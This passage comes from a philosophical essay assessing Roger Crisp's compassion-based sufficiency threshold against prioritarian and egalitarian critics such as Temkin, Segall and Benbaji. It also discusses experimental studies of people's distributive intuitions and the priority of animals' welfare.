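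Crisp rather doubts that most compassionate people would feel the same concern for John in both versions, but his reply depends instead on what the spectator would feel. The spectator feels less for John if John's responsibility for his plight weakens his claim to help. Temkin had foreseen such a reply and objected that it only brings fairness into our understanding of compassion. Crisp answers that desert makes the difference, not fairness. He means that John is less deserving of help, not that he deserves to suffer.

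One way to decide between them is to remove the inequality. Suppose everybody is as miserable as John, some through their own recklessness and some because of falling branches, and there is a single dose of medicine. Nobody is worse off than anybody else, yet the case for giving the medicine to a victim of bad luck still seems stronger. Temkin could say that it is unfair for the reckless and the unlucky to fare equally, but then he would be using desert to explain the unfairness. Crisp's argument seems stronger on this narrow point.

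Appealing to desert helps Crisp less than one might expect, because he has doubts about desert himself. Later in the same reply, he points out that our gut feelings about desert rest on assumptions about free will that nobody has securely justified, and he suggests that the idea may have disreputable origins. If those doubts are sound, John's choice doesn't weaken his claim at all, and the spectator should feel as much for him in the first version as in the second. Crisp allows for this, since he says only that desert explains the difference between the cases if there is one. But we can't find out whether there is one by consulting the spectator, because we first have to decide whether responsibility weakens a claim and then give the spectator feelings to match.

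### Three designs of spectator

Smith's spectator judges feelings and conduct. He approves of somebody's reaction if he can share it when he imagines himself in that person's situation. He can't share the distress of a man who howls over a scratch, so he thinks the howling improper. Smith thought that small vexations arouse no sympathy while deep affliction arouses a great deal, which is close to Crisp's idea that compassion is concerned only with nontrivial benefits. He also thought that our regard for a multitude consists of separate regards for the individuals in it. But he gives his spectator ordinary human sympathies, corrected for ignorance and self-interest, and no formula for weighing one person's affliction against another's. Such a spectator might well prefer 50/50 to 10/90, but Smith's account doesn't establish how strongly he would prefer it, or up to what level he would favour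 the worse off.

Utilitarians do supply a formula. Steven Sverdlik notes in *Compassion and Sympathy as Moral Motivation* that philosophers often present utilitarianism as simply articulating an ideal of sympathy. On a familiar version, the spectator takes on everybody's desires as if they were his own, then prefers whatever satisfies them best overall.

John Rawls attacked this spectator in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A single person can sensibly put up with a bad year for the sake of two good ones, because the same person lives through all three. Rawls complained that the sympathetic spectator conflates many people into one by extending this way of choosing to a whole society. To the spectator, moving from 50/50 to 10/90 looks like rearranging the good and bad years within a life, although 1,000 people lose forty units each and a different 1,000 people gain them. Rawls concluded that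 utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons.

A common form of this complaint is that utilitarians care about happiness and not about individuals. Crisp replies that nobody can bring it against his spectator, who recognises the distinction between persons. To that extent, he regards compassion as a personal virtue, a concern for particular people, rather than an impersonal one.

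That does distinguish his spectator from a utilitarian one. Whether it fully answers Rawls is less clear, and a case from Shlomi Segall's *What is the Point of Sufficiency?* (2016) helps show why. Segall sets the threshold at 20. Bob, a patient, is equally likely to be at 19 or 21, and nobody can tell which before he has to choose between two treatments. The first raises him to 21 if he is at 19, and the second raises him to 30 if he is at 21. Otherwise they do nothing. The first therefore guarantees him 21, while the second gives him an even chance of 19 or 30, an average of 24.5. Some very cautious people would take the first, but Segall thinks the second is plausibly in Bob's best interests. If Bob is in a coma and his guardian gives absolute priority to benefits below the threshold, the guardian will choose the first. The guardian can tell Bob that he did it for Bob's sake. Segall says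 that this is certainly no vice, but not particularly virtuous either.

The guardian would choose the same way if 19 and 21 were the levels of two different people, only one of whom he could help. Somebody at 21 may then have to give way to somebody at 19, but Bob's case involves no such conflict between people. If the compassionate spectator treats the two cases alike, he ignores the difference that Rawls accused the utilitarian of ignoring. Crisp could say that the spectator's priorities apply only when several people are involved, but Segall doubts that a view about which outcomes are better can give the threshold no weight whenever only one person is involved. To explain the restriction, a defender would have to give the spectator some further trait, such as respect for what each person would choose for himself.

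Roderick Firth's spectator, from his article *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), has a different purpose, which is to analyse the meaning of ethical statements. On his analysis, to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. An ideal observer is omniscient about nonethical facts and omnipercipient, meaning that he can vividly imagine all of them at once, including what every life is like from the inside. He is disinterested and dispassionate, so he has no personal stake and no emotions such as jealousy that single out particular individuals. He is also consistent, and otherwise a normal human being. No human is omniscient or omnipercipient, though an AI might come closer. Firth's analysis doesn't require that an ideal observer exist.

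Firth's list includes no virtues. He was trying to explain ethical terms without using any, so he couldn't stipulate that the observer be just, or that he feel compassion only when he ought to. Without such a stipulation, the list doesn't determine whether the observer prefers 50/50 to 10/90. An observer who vividly imagines every life might be moved more by the misery at 10 than by the joy at 90, and prefer equality. Another might be moved equally by both, and be indifferent. Both could be consistent and have no favourites. Only the last item on the list, normality, could rule out either observer, but normal human beings disagree about this too.

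A minimal description of the spectator is easy to accept but doesn't settle the disputed cases. To settle them, we have to include the disputed trait in the description. Rawls similarly observed that no principles follow from the definition of an impartial spectator until we add assumptions about his psychology.

Crisp acknowledges that his model relies on the idea that compassion is an admirable trait, and that "pragmatic" or "tough-minded" spectators would arrive at quite different principles. He doesn't describe these spectators, but a tough-minded one might admire self-reliance and think that special concern should stop once people can survive. A pragmatic one might favour whichever distribution causes the least trouble. Both could be impartial, so impartiality gives no reason to prefer Crisp's spectator to them.

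Crisp gives the spectator compassion because he thinks a spectator with no special concern for the badly off has a vice. He may since have become less confident that compassion is important. Crisp's *Compassion and Beyond* (2008) examines the ordinary emotion and its corresponding virtue, and rejects Martha Nussbaum's influential Aristotelian account. According to Alfred Archer, Crisp held in 2008 that a virtuous person's central moral motive is rational benevolence, and that sharing in other people's suffering should not play a significant role. The two positions are consistent, because a trait can be useful in a theory of distribution and still be a poor guide in daily life. But benevolence is the utilitarian spectator's trait, and if it is also the virtuous person's main motive, it is less obvious that a spectator who has benevolence but lacks compassion has a vice.

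### The man who strikes gold

Segall asks the more basic question of how anyone's compassion could explain why one outcome is better than another. His target is telic sufficientarianism, the view that an outcome is better in at least one respect if people have enough. (He sets aside views about what people owe to one another.) He looks for a value that could support this view. One candidate, which he finds in Crisp, is the virtue people show when they respond to the needy with compassion.

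His counterexample is a man below the threshold who strikes a vein of gold and ends up well above it. Nobody has shown him any compassion, so the world has no more virtue in it than before. Yet every sufficientarian would say that the outcome is better. So the virtue of whoever distributes benefits can't be what makes it better for people to have enough.

The argument works against that view, but Crisp probably doesn't hold it. His spectator ranks outcomes regardless of how they came about. The spectator prefers the outcome in which the man has gold because the man is badly off in the other one. A utilitarian's spectator likewise prefers a world in which good weather has made people happy, and no utilitarian thinks that this world contains more benevolence. Temkin, crediting Jeff McMahan, had already clarified that for Crisp it matters whether circumstances warrant compassion, and that our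 psychological reaction to them has no moral weight.

In a footnote, Segall allows that Crisp may use compassion only to locate the threshold, not to explain its importance. His objection to this version is better than his main argument. If compassion helps us find the threshold only because it tends to accompany something else, such as justice, then we should look to justice directly. If only the circumstances matter morally, it isn't clear what the spectator adds.

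Segall also says that Crisp grounds his account in John Stuart Mill's theory of moral sentiment. This seems to conflate two parts of Crisp's article. Crisp takes the spectator from Smith and draws on Mill for a debunking explanation of justice. Mill, as Crisp reads him, thought the sentiment of justice grew out of natural tendencies toward self-defence and sympathy, and Crisp models his own speculation about envy and fairness on that explanation.

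The debunking story is awkward for Crisp, however, because compassion may have equally humble origins. He says in a footnote that he isn't recommending any particular conception of compassion, "cognitive or hard-wired". If it is hard-wired, people acquired it through a process no more rational than the one that gave them envy. The impartiality of theorized compassion doesn't set it apart, since in his story envy also became impartial before becoming a principle of fairness. Humble origins therefore either count against both principles or don't settle much about either.

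### Can compassion say where the line is?

Arneson's doubt about thresholds was originally a criticism of Nussbaum, who thinks society should bring every citizen above a basic threshold. In the passage Benbaji quotes, Arneson says there is "a smooth continuum of possible levels of overall capability for flourishing", and asks why anyone should put the threshold at one point on it and not higher or lower. Crisp answers that compassion supplies a principled and nonarbitrary basis for a threshold.

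Three spectators can all be impartial and compassionate and still disagree about whom to help. Suppose the first one's compassion ends at 30 and the second's at 60. The third is a prioritarian, whose compassion fades gradually and ends only at the highest level anyone can reach. They can give ten units to somebody at 40 or twelve units to somebody at 70. The first spectator thinks both people have enough, and if he follows benevolence above his threshold, he helps the person at 70, who will gain more. The second helps the person at 40, and would do so however many people at 70 could be helped instead. The third also helps the person at 40, but on Crisp's schedule of weights he would switch as soon as two people at 70 could gain twelve units each.

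Crisp has to say which of these is his spectator. He can't appeal to the ordinary meaning of "compassion", because ordinary compassion extends to well-off people with headaches, which is why he set it aside. He can say that only one of the three has compassion that tracks just claims. But to identify that one, we would first have to know which claims are just, and this is what Arneson and the prioritarians wanted to know. Benbaji concludes that Crisp needs an independent criterion of justice. Saying that the prioritarian's compassion fails to track justice restates the sufficiency view.

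Crisp had noticed a danger of this kind. In his original article, he considers making the spectator just instead of compassionate, but decides against it because what justice requires in distribution "is exactly what we are trying to decide". He chose compassion so that he could approach the question without first assuming what justice requires. His reply to Temkin, published three months later, comes close to undoing this, because a spectator whose compassion tracks just claims is hard to distinguish from a just spectator.

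One way for Crisp to resist Benbaji is to drop the word "tracks" and say that claims are just *because* the spectator would feel compassion for the people who make them. There would then be no earlier fact about justice for the spectator to detect, so he would not need to know what is just before reacting. But we would still have to specify his compassion without mentioning justice, and all three spectators would still be candidates.

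A more promising idea is to get the spectator's traits from somewhere other than a theory of distribution. *Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity* proposes doing this in two steps. First, we ask which traits psychologically healthy human beings consider ideal. People with those traits are semi-ideal observers. Second, we give the ideal observer the traits that semi-ideal observers consider ideal. This method doesn't require us to know in advance where the threshold is.

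This procedure may not give Crisp the spectator he wants. Most healthy people would presumably admire somebody who felt compassion for a well-off woman in pain, and many would admire compassion for John even when his misery is his own fault. Temkin evidently would. The second step might correct some of these opinions, but there is no particular reason to expect it to produce a spectator whose special concern stops at a definite level. The procedure would also make the spectator's compassion indirectly ours, which Crisp denied in his reply to Temkin.

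The most modest defence is that a heuristic doesn't have to prove anything. We are confident that relief for people in serious pain comes before chocolates for the rich, and Crisp is confident that somebody at 80 has no special claim to wine. A spectator with theorized compassion fits both judgements, and imagining him helps us correct for favouritism. This much survives Benbaji's objection, because a model fitted to our judgements can still help us organise them and notice any that don't belong with the rest.

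Appealing to the spectator's compassion can't settle disputed cases. Our confident judgements about torture and fine wine are compatible with a wide range of thresholds, and within that range the spectator reacts however we design him to. So Crisp can't make his verdict on the person at 22 more plausible by pointing out that compassion ends at 25, because we chose where it ends. When he does say how much is enough, he suggests that eighty years of high-quality life on this planet would be enough for any being. That may be right, but he describes it as his own intuition and doesn't derive it from the spectator's compassion.

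Benbaji tries to answer Arneson without using compassion. He argues that a smooth scale of welfare can have real breaks. His clearest example is personhood. The capacities that make somebody a person come in degrees, but he thinks that being a person is all or nothing, and that somebody who stops being a person no longer has a life worth living. Suppose this happens below –30. One man is just above that level and will fall to –31 unless he gets some resources. Another is at –25, and the same resources would raise him to –20. The second man would gain more welfare, but Benbaji expects most of us to think it more urgent to help the first. If the first man's status as a person were secure, that urgency would disappear, even though he would be at almost the same level.

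Benbaji thinks philosophers overlook such breaks because they represent everything with numbers, which make the loss of personhood look like a drop of one unit. He admits that in reality the boundary is very blurred. Still, the example is a reasonable answer to the claim that no point on the scale could be special, and Crisp could use the same strategy. If a comparable break existed at the level of "enough", the spectator's compassion could end there for a reason that doesn't presuppose the sufficiency view.

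The example is much less help in finding that break. A man at –29 is still a person, but nobody would call him well off for that reason, and the line Crisp needs is far higher. The nearest thing to it in Benbaji's account is the luxury threshold, but nothing comparable to the loss of personhood happens to people when they cross it. A luxury is, roughly, something a person can do without and still have enough, so we can't use the word to locate the threshold until we know how much is enough.

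## Does compassion for the worse off stop?

Crisp's main evidence that special concern ends is his own reaction to the Beverly Hills case. The Rich are at 80 and the Super-rich at 90, and he sees no reason to give fine wine to the Rich first. Anyone who shares this reaction has reason to believe in a threshold, even if no spectator can tell her where it is. But people may react this way for reasons that have nothing to do with a threshold.

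### Money in Beverly Hills

Temkin suspects that readers respond to the names of the groups and overlook the numbers. "Beverly Hills" brings to mind an actress who earns $20 million a picture and an actor who earns $1 million. Both have far more money than they need, so we assume they are equally well off. If they are, nobody in this debate has a reason to favour the actor. A reader could therefore share Crisp's reaction and still believe in priority at every level of welfare.

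Crisp replies that the two groups are the only people in his example, which answers some of Temkin's points. Temkin condemns giving the rich more luxury while millions of children die every year from preventable causes, but there are no such children in Crisp's example. Temkin also suggests that egalitarians could measure inequality by how far people are from the median. In the real world both groups are above the median, so a gift to either increases inequality by the same amount, and an egalitarian can be as indifferent as Crisp about which group gets it. In Crisp's example the median is 90, so giving wine to the Rich reduces inequality, while giving it to the Super-rich increases it.

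The reply is less effective on money. Crisp says he chose the name to tap into the common view that Beverly Hills residents have enough, "whether money or welfare", and that he wanted to hone this intuition into a general principle. But if the original intuition was about money, removing everybody else from the world doesn't turn it into an intuition about welfare. A better test would compare two people whose lives are both plainly excellent but differ in quality.

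### Andrea and Becky

Temkin offers such a test, using his two daughters. Andrea and Becky both have deep friendships, fantastic careers, high self-esteem and long, healthy lives ahead of them. Andrea does slightly better on every count, and neither deserves the difference. Andrea is also lucky enough to find a $20 bill on every weekly walk, which brightens her day each time. Becky walks more often, takes similar paths and looks just as carefully, but never finds anything. She doesn't envy her sister and may not even know about the money. If Temkin were walking with them and saw a $20 bill, he would cover it with his foot until Andrea had passed, then let Becky find it.

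Temkin agrees with Crisp that Becky's life doesn't call for compassion, but he would still put her first. He concludes that priority for the worse off can continue where compassion stops. Crisp replies that Becky has no claim of justice to the money. He thinks it would be kinder and more efficient for her to find it, because the experience would be new to her and Andrea is used to it. This explanation puts Becky first because she would gain more, a reason any utilitarian would accept. But Temkin had stipulated that Andrea never loses the thrill of finding money. If we keep that stipulation and suppose that the sisters would gain equally, Crisp has to say that it makes no difference who finds the money.

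A bigger complication is that Temkin is their father. Parents ought to be even-handed with their children, which may include compensating one child when luck keeps favouring the other. The case would be cleaner if it involved two strangers, and if Andrea would enjoy the money very slightly more. If special concern for the worse off ends at the threshold, and only the amount of welfare counts above it, Andrea should get the bill because of that slight difference. Anyone who would still give it to Becky thinks that being worse off counts for something, even in a life as good as hers.

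Temkin then varies how millions of other people are doing, while the sisters' own lives stay the same and everyone is equally deserving.

| Where the sisters stand | Crisp | Prioritarian | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best off of all | No priority for Becky | Becky before Andrea | Becky before Andrea, though her finding the money matters less than in the other two scenarios |
| Worst off of all | No priority for Becky, or for the sisters over anybody else | Becky before Andrea by the same margin, and both before everybody else | Becky before Andrea, and both before everybody else |
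| Andrea best off, Becky worst off | No priority for Becky | Becky before Andrea by the same margin | Becky before Andrea by an especially wide margin |

On Crisp's view, the answer is the same throughout because both sisters always have enough. A prioritarian's answer is also constant, since she looks only at how well each sister's life goes, and that never changes. An egalitarian cares how the sisters compare with everyone else. Temkin finds the egalitarian verdicts compelling but accepts that people with other intuitions may side with Crisp or the prioritarians.

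Crisp answers with his own variation. Temkin sees a $20 bill on the path, but this time he can't arrange for Becky to find it, and his bad back prevents him from picking it up himself. He can either let Andrea find it or kick it into a fast-flowing stream. Becky will never know either way. On Temkin's view, there is some reason to kick it into the stream, because otherwise Andrea will get even further ahead of her sister. Crisp can't accept that, and suspects many others can't either.

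This is the levelling-down objection again, and it is effective against an egalitarian who looks only at the two sisters. It is less effective if the sisters are the worst off of all. In that case, finding the $20 would put Andrea further ahead of Becky but closer to millions of better-off people, so an egalitarian might well want her to have it. The variation also doesn't show that Becky has no priority when either sister could find the bill. A prioritarian can put Becky first in the original case and still leave the bill for Andrea in this one, because it would do Andrea some good and kicking it away would help nobody.

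Crisp also hopes to explain away our concern about Becky's bad luck with his story about the origins of fairness, which in his reply begins with resentment instead of envy. A hunter-gatherer who has found no berries is angry at a companion who has found plenty, and he would be less angry if the companion dropped them all into a pond. This story doesn't fit someone who wants Becky to find the money but wouldn't want Andrea to lose it. That person wants Becky to have something good, and Becky would get nothing good from Andrea dropping the bill in the stream.

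### Concern that fades without ending

Prioritarians can agree that Becky's extra claim is slight, since they hold only that it never disappears. In *Prioritarianism*, Adler and Holtug (2019) define the view as ranking outcomes by the sum of a strictly increasing and strictly concave function of each person's welfare. If the function is *g* and people's levels of welfare are *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, the value of an outcome is *g*(*w*₁) + *g*(*w*₂) + …. "Strictly increasing" means that more welfare for anybody always makes the outcome better. "Strictly concave" means that each extra unit adds less than the one before it, however well off the person already is. Crisp can accept a function like this for people below the threshold, but above it he needs a straight line, on which each extra unit adds the same amount.

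Adler and Holtug list several conditions that the priority view satisfies, and three of them help locate the disagreement. Under the Pigou–Dalton condition, moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if the total stays the same and the two don't change places. Taking five units from somebody at 95 and giving them to somebody at 85 leaves both at 90, which a prioritarian counts as better. With a threshold of 80, Crisp sees no improvement. Separability means that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to which option is better. This is why the prioritarian's margin between the sisters is constant, and why Temkin rejects her view. Continuity roughly means that tiny changes in people's welfare can't reverse a clear verdict. Crisp's absolute priority violates this condition at the threshold.

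A weak sufficiency view, on which priority for the worse off shrinks to zero as they approach the threshold, can satisfy both separability and continuity. Its defenders disagree with prioritarians only about whether the Pigou–Dalton condition holds at every level of well-being.

Nils Holtug argues against views with a single threshold using what *Reflective equilibrium in practice and model selection* (Inoue, Shimizu and colleagues, 2024) calls the Left-Behind case. An economic boom makes everyone in the world much better off except for one person, who stays exactly at the threshold. On a view like Crisp's, she has no more claim to the next benefit than anybody else. Robert Huseby, who defends a sufficiency view with two thresholds, replies that she would find it very hard to be content among people so much better off, and so has a claim to be raised to a higher threshold at which she would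 be content. But if comparing herself with others makes her unhappy, her welfare is already lower than the case says it is. We can also suppose that she is content at Huseby's higher threshold while everybody else rises further. Holtug's objection then applies again, and anyone who believes in a final threshold has to accept that she has no special claim.

Crisp's schedule of weights makes the priority view look worse in the Beverly Hills case than it needs to. His weights fall by one at each step, so the next unit has a weight of 91 for a person at 10 and 81 for a person at 20, a fairly small difference. At 80 and 90 the weights are 21 and 11, so a unit for the Rich, who are at 80, counts almost twice as much as a unit for people at 90. The schedule therefore makes the same ten-unit gap matter proportionally more among people with superb lives than among people with terrible ones, which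 a prioritarian has no reason to accept.

She could instead say that the next unit for a person at level *w* has a weight of 1 + 100/2^(*w*/5), so that the extra weight for being badly off halves every five units. At level 10 the weight is 26. At 80 it is about 1.0015, and at 90 about 1.0004. If ten Rich and ten Super-rich people could each gain two units of welfare from wine, the Rich would still come first, but only by about a tenth of one per cent. If the Super-rich would enjoy theirs even 0.2 per cent more, they would get it. (This curve doesn't solve every problem. In the case of the ten people in pain, it would switch to the chocolates once there were about 7,200 rich people to receive them.)

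Nobody can tell by intuition whether a reason is this weak or absent. Crisp's report that he sees nothing to be said for favouring the Rich is therefore hardly evidence for a threshold rather than a curve that has nearly flattened out. The case of Andrea and Becky doesn't give prioritarians much support either. If somebody would hide the bill for Becky even though Andrea would enjoy it noticeably more, a difference of a tenth of one per cent doesn't explain why. They are probably responding to fairness, as Temkin is, or to what a father owes his daughters.

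Prioritarians can also let the weight of an extra unit of welfare shrink toward zero without reaching it as a person becomes better off. In *The Monstrous Conclusion*, Stroppa defends a version on which the moral importance of a person's welfare approaches an upper limit but never reaches it. Stroppa wants to avoid the conclusion that, for any population, there is a better one consisting of a single individual, the "Monster" of the title. This version is the closest match to a spectator whose compassion fades but never stops.

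Prioritarians can accept the objection that "compassion" is the wrong word for what anybody feels about a life like Becky's. They usually present their view as a ranking of outcomes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* does, and such a ranking doesn't depend on any emotion. But they then need another explanation of why Becky's lower level should matter when she lacks nothing important. Temkin points out that answering "because she is worse off" only asserts the view that Crisp has challenged them to defend. Temkin is right, but Crisp also needs an independent reason for thinking that the extra weight falls to zero.

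### A whole life or a bad week

Most of the examples give each person one number for her whole life. But people with excellent lives have terrible days, and whether the spectator looks at the life or the day makes a great difference to the threshold. Crisp's two cases about Rich and Poor, which he calls Cinema Ticket and Painful Death, require the spectator to look at both.

In Cinema Ticket, Crisp would give the ticket to Poor rather than to Rich, who has a headache. If we look only at the present, the two are tied, since both are at 10 and would gain one unit. Only their whole lives, at 100 for Rich and 10 for Poor, can explain why Poor should get the ticket. In Painful Death, Crisp would relieve the dying Rich's pain before giving Poor a small lasting benefit, but a judgement based on whole lives would favour Poor. On Crisp's schedule, Rich's gain from 100 to 101 has a weight of 1, while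 Poor's gain from 30 to 31 has a weight of 71. To favour Rich, we have to look at the present, where relieving her pain raises her from 5 to 25, a gain with a value of 1,730.

If Poor has years to live, adding up the weighted value of each day doesn't support Crisp's verdict either. Suppose Rich takes five days to die. Relieving her pain is then worth 8,650 in total, while Poor's benefit is worth 71 a day for as long as she lives, so Poor's total is higher after about four months. Crisp's verdict therefore requires giving Rich's suffering some further importance because it is so bad while it lasts. He suggests in a footnote that present suffering may have a similar importance within a single life, since it may be reasonable to avoid severe suffering now even if that makes one's life less valuable overall.

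Painful Death also bears on the threshold in a way Crisp doesn't discuss. Rich's life as a whole is at 100, above any threshold Crisp could want. If compassion requires a person to be below the threshold both now and over her whole life, Rich can never qualify. Compassion can favour her only if being badly off now is enough to put her below it.

But then compassion for a well-off person stops only while she is doing well, and starts again whenever she suffers badly enough. This is hard to accept if people below the threshold have absolute priority. Suppose the threshold is 50 and Rich has a headache that puts her at 10 for the day. Somebody else has been at 51 all his life, and we could raise him to 90 permanently. Relieving the headache is a nontrivial benefit, so it would have to come first. A prioritarian also has to decide how much weight to give to a life and how much to a day, but she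 can let a large enough lasting benefit outweigh a day's relief.

### Experiments with third parties

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what most people would think, and a few researchers have asked people what they think. In the most useful experiments, the participants have nothing to gain.

Between 1987 and 2003, several teams asked people to choose among principles for distributing income, and found consistent support for maximising income subject to a floor that nobody may fall below. Allard and Cova point out in *Equality Beyond Needs-Satisfaction* that this preference could reflect either support for sufficiency or a compromise between equality and efficiency. They ran three experiments in the United States to test whether concern for the worse off persists once people have enough.

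Participants read about an imaginary democracy in which people's incomes almost always match their abilities and efforts, then said whether it would be fairest to raise, keep or lower the minimum wage of $1,000 a month. Meeting all basic needs cost $200 a month in one version of the society and $1,400 in the other. Allard and Cova designed the choices so that each $150 rise for the poorest quarter of the population took $50 from each of the three richer quarters. The average income stayed the same, so increasing total income could not be a reason for raising the wage.

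Among the 196 people whose answers counted in the first experiment, 57.7% would raise the wage when needs were unmet and 36.4% when they were met. When needs were unmet, 29% chose exactly $1,450, the lowest available wage above the $1,400 line, compared with 5% when needs were met. People evidently care about lifting others over a threshold. The size of the gap between rich and poor made no detectable difference in this experiment. It did in the second, with 221 people, in which the richest quarter earned either five or twenty-five times the minimum wage. Even with basic needs met, 42.9% would raise the wage when the gap was small and 55.8% when it was large.

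The third experiment tested whether concern for the worse off ends at some level of income. In a society where $200 still covered basic needs, the minimum wage was either $1,000 or $3,000. If people stop caring about the worse off once they are comfortable, far fewer should want to raise the $3,000 wage than the $1,000 wage. But 46% would raise the $1,000 wage and 39.3% would raise the $3,000 wage, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

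This counts against a threshold at the level of comfort, but not very strongly. With 176 participants in total, the experiment could easily have missed a drop of ten percentage points. Allard and Cova also tripled everyone else's income along with the minimum wage, so the gap between the top and bottom quarters grew from $24,000 to $72,000 a month. The wider gap may have made some participants care more about the poorest, while others may have cared less because the poorest had more. The poorest were also far from rich. Participants gave an average rating of 4.03 out of 5 when asked whether a person on $3,000 leads a decent life.

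We also cannot conclude that the other 60.7% believed in a threshold. They might have thought that the better paid deserved their money, or simply been reluctant to interfere. One participant wrote, "If [a society] is working well, don't mess with it."

Inoue and colleagues came closer to testing the Beverly Hills case. They randomly assigned each of 2,707 people in Japan to see a chart of one of ten pairs of societies. Each society had two members. In each pair, one society had unequal incomes and the other had equal incomes with the same total. Dashed lines marked 2.5 million yen a year, described as enough for a barely healthy and cultured life, and 4 million yen, described as enough for a healthy and cultured life. The researchers asked people which set of incomes they preferred, and how strongly.

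In the Beverly Hills case, where all the incomes were above the upper line, more people preferred the unequal society than the equal one. In the version of the Left-Behind case, they preferred the equal society. The second result doesn't tell us whether concern ends at a high level, even though the two together look like what a sufficientarian would predict. Unlike in Holtug's case, the person left behind is below the *lower* line. The Beverly Hills result is puzzling for everyone, because if priority had merely run out, people should have been indifferent between two societies with the same total income, yet many favoured the unequal one. Also, 4 million yen is only about the average income in Japan.

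Inoue and colleagues then compared two statistical models of all the answers, one built on prioritarian ideas and one on the two thresholds. They used the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that includes a penalty for extra variables, with lower scores being better. The prioritarian model scored 9,595.4 and the sufficiency model 9,598.4, so the researchers concluded only that they could not claim a better fit for sufficiency. The thresholds seemed to matter, especially the upper one. People leaned further toward equality when one member of the unequal society was above the upper threshold and the other was below it. But the researchers had drawn the thresholds on the chart and explained what they meant, which may have encouraged people to use them.

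In *Winter is coming*, Bauer, Romann and colleagues (2023) asked impartial observers about needs for survival, decency, belonging and autonomy, and found that the observers ranked some kinds of need above others. This suggests that concern weakens in stages as people's more important needs are met, which fits Benbaji's several thresholds at least as well as Crisp's single one. The study doesn't show whether any concern remains once all these needs are met.

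In *The impact of need on distributive decisions*, Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger (2020) assigned laboratory participants different thresholds of need. Many responded to other people's thresholds, but less often as the thresholds rose, with a sudden drop once somebody needed more than an equal share. The participants had a stake in the outcome, so the drop may reflect reluctance to give up money. It doesn't show where an uninvolved person's concern would end.

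There is also some evidence against absolute priority. *How to Do Empirical Political Philosophy* examines an argument by the political philosopher David Miller, who uses studies of lay opinion to support the claim that people give needs priority over other considerations, but not absolute priority. Allard and Cova's results are consistent with this. Even when the minimum wage didn't cover basic needs, 42% of participants in their first experiment and 34% in their second declined to raise it.

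None of these experiments directly shows what an impartial spectator would feel. The participants judged incomes, while Crisp's threshold is a level of welfare. They relied on a chart or a few paragraphs, while the spectator enters fully into everybody's situation. They could take merit into account, which Crisp sets aside in his examples. Because the spectator's compassion is a modified version of the ordinary virtue, Crisp can also classify a widely shared concern for people above the threshold as benevolence rather than compassion.

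Crisp can't dismiss popular opinion altogether, because he defends his strange examples partly by saying that most people in the audiences he and Temkin have addressed still have clear intuitions about them. Allard and Cova don't think a popular vote can settle a moral question, but they do think philosophers who contradict ordinary intuitions should explain why those intuitions are mistaken. Opinion was divided in their third experiment, so Crisp would have to explain why 39.3% still wanted to help people who had fifteen times what they needed, and prioritarians would have to explain why most people did not.

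## Is the threshold the same for every being?

Crisp extends compassion beyond humans. Toward the end of his article, he states his sufficiency principle, that compassion for "any being B" is appropriate up to the level of welfare at which B can live a sufficiently good life. The compassion principle covers what we owe to those below the threshold, and the sufficiency principle is supposed to set that threshold by tying it to having enough.

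"Sufficiently good" could refer to an absolute threshold, a single level of welfare that a dog, a human and any other creature would have to reach before compassion for them ceased. Or it could mean good enough for a being with B's capacities, in which case a dog might have enough at a level that would be wretched for a human. Crisp leans toward the absolute reading, and he knows it has a strange consequence for dogs.

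### Biscuits before pain relief

| Outcome | Each of 1,000 humans | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 6 | 3 |
| Pain relief for the humans | 20 | 3 |
| Better biscuits for the dog | 6 | 4 |

The 1,000 humans are in considerable pain and the dog is contented. We can either relieve the humans' pain or give the dog better biscuits for the rest of its life, which Crisp treats as a small but not trivial benefit. If the threshold is 5, the dog is below it and the humans are above it, so a gain of one unit for the dog has absolute priority over a gain of fourteen units for each human.

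Crisp defends the claim that a contented dog is worse off than a human in pain by arguing that the most widely held theories of welfare all rank most human lives above the lives of other animals. If welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, humans have more kinds of pleasure and more years in which to enjoy them. If it is the satisfaction of desires, humans have more desires, and more complex ones. Most humans also have more of goods such as knowledge and friendship. But these claims are about most humans, and they don't settle how a contented dog compares with somebody who spends much of her life in considerable pain. On the pleasure theory, the dog might well be better off. This is a fault in the example more than in the argument, because we can replace these humans with others whose lives are plainly better than the dog's.

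A threshold of 5 is also too low for Crisp's purposes, since it leaves people in considerable pain without the spectator's compassion. If the threshold is 25, the humans and the dog are all below it, and level, numbers and size of benefit all count. On the schedule of weights that Crisp used against the priority view, raising one human from 6 to 20 has a value of 1,239 and the dog's biscuits have a value of 98, so the humans get their pain relief. It would take 12,643 dogs to outweigh all 1,000 humans, which may still seem too few. But the same problem arises just above the new threshold. If the humans are at 26, the dog's biscuits take priority over raising any number of humans to 100.

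The dog's priority is also permanent. A human at 20 leaves the priority group as soon as she rises above 25. If the best life any dog can have is at 5, nothing we give the dog will take it out of the group, so it keeps its absolute priority for as long as we can do anything nontrivial for it.

Crisp says he is "prepared seriously to entertain" the dog's priority. Most people feel more for suffering humans than for contented dogs, but he doesn't trust their feelings here, and invites readers to compare common attitudes to slavery with those to factory farming. A benevolent spectator would ignore species, and Crisp suggests that a compassionate one might too, responding only to a being's overall level of welfare. He can even bring himself to feel something like compassion for contented animals, though he admits that "pity" may be a better word.

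The Cambridge metaphysician J. M. E. McTaggart is said to have felt this too. McMahan, in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (1996), repeats a story that McTaggart would not turn his cat out of his favourite armchair because he pitied it for being a cat and not a person.

The analogy with benevolence supports less than Crisp wants it to. Impartiality requires the spectator to ignore species as such, but it leaves open whether he should respond to how much welfare a being has or to how far it falls short of what it could have. A spectator who responded to the shortfall would feel no special compassion for the contented dog, and he would be no less impartial.

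Benbaji doubts that people reject the biscuits out of prejudice for their own species. Benefits to humans tend to be much larger than benefits to animals, and a rule of absolute priority can't take this into account. He is surely right about the case as Crisp describes it, but the size of the benefits can't be the whole explanation. Suppose one human at 6 and the dog at 3 could each gain one unit. Many people would still help the human, although the benefits are equal and each would go to only one individual.

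### Doing well for a dog

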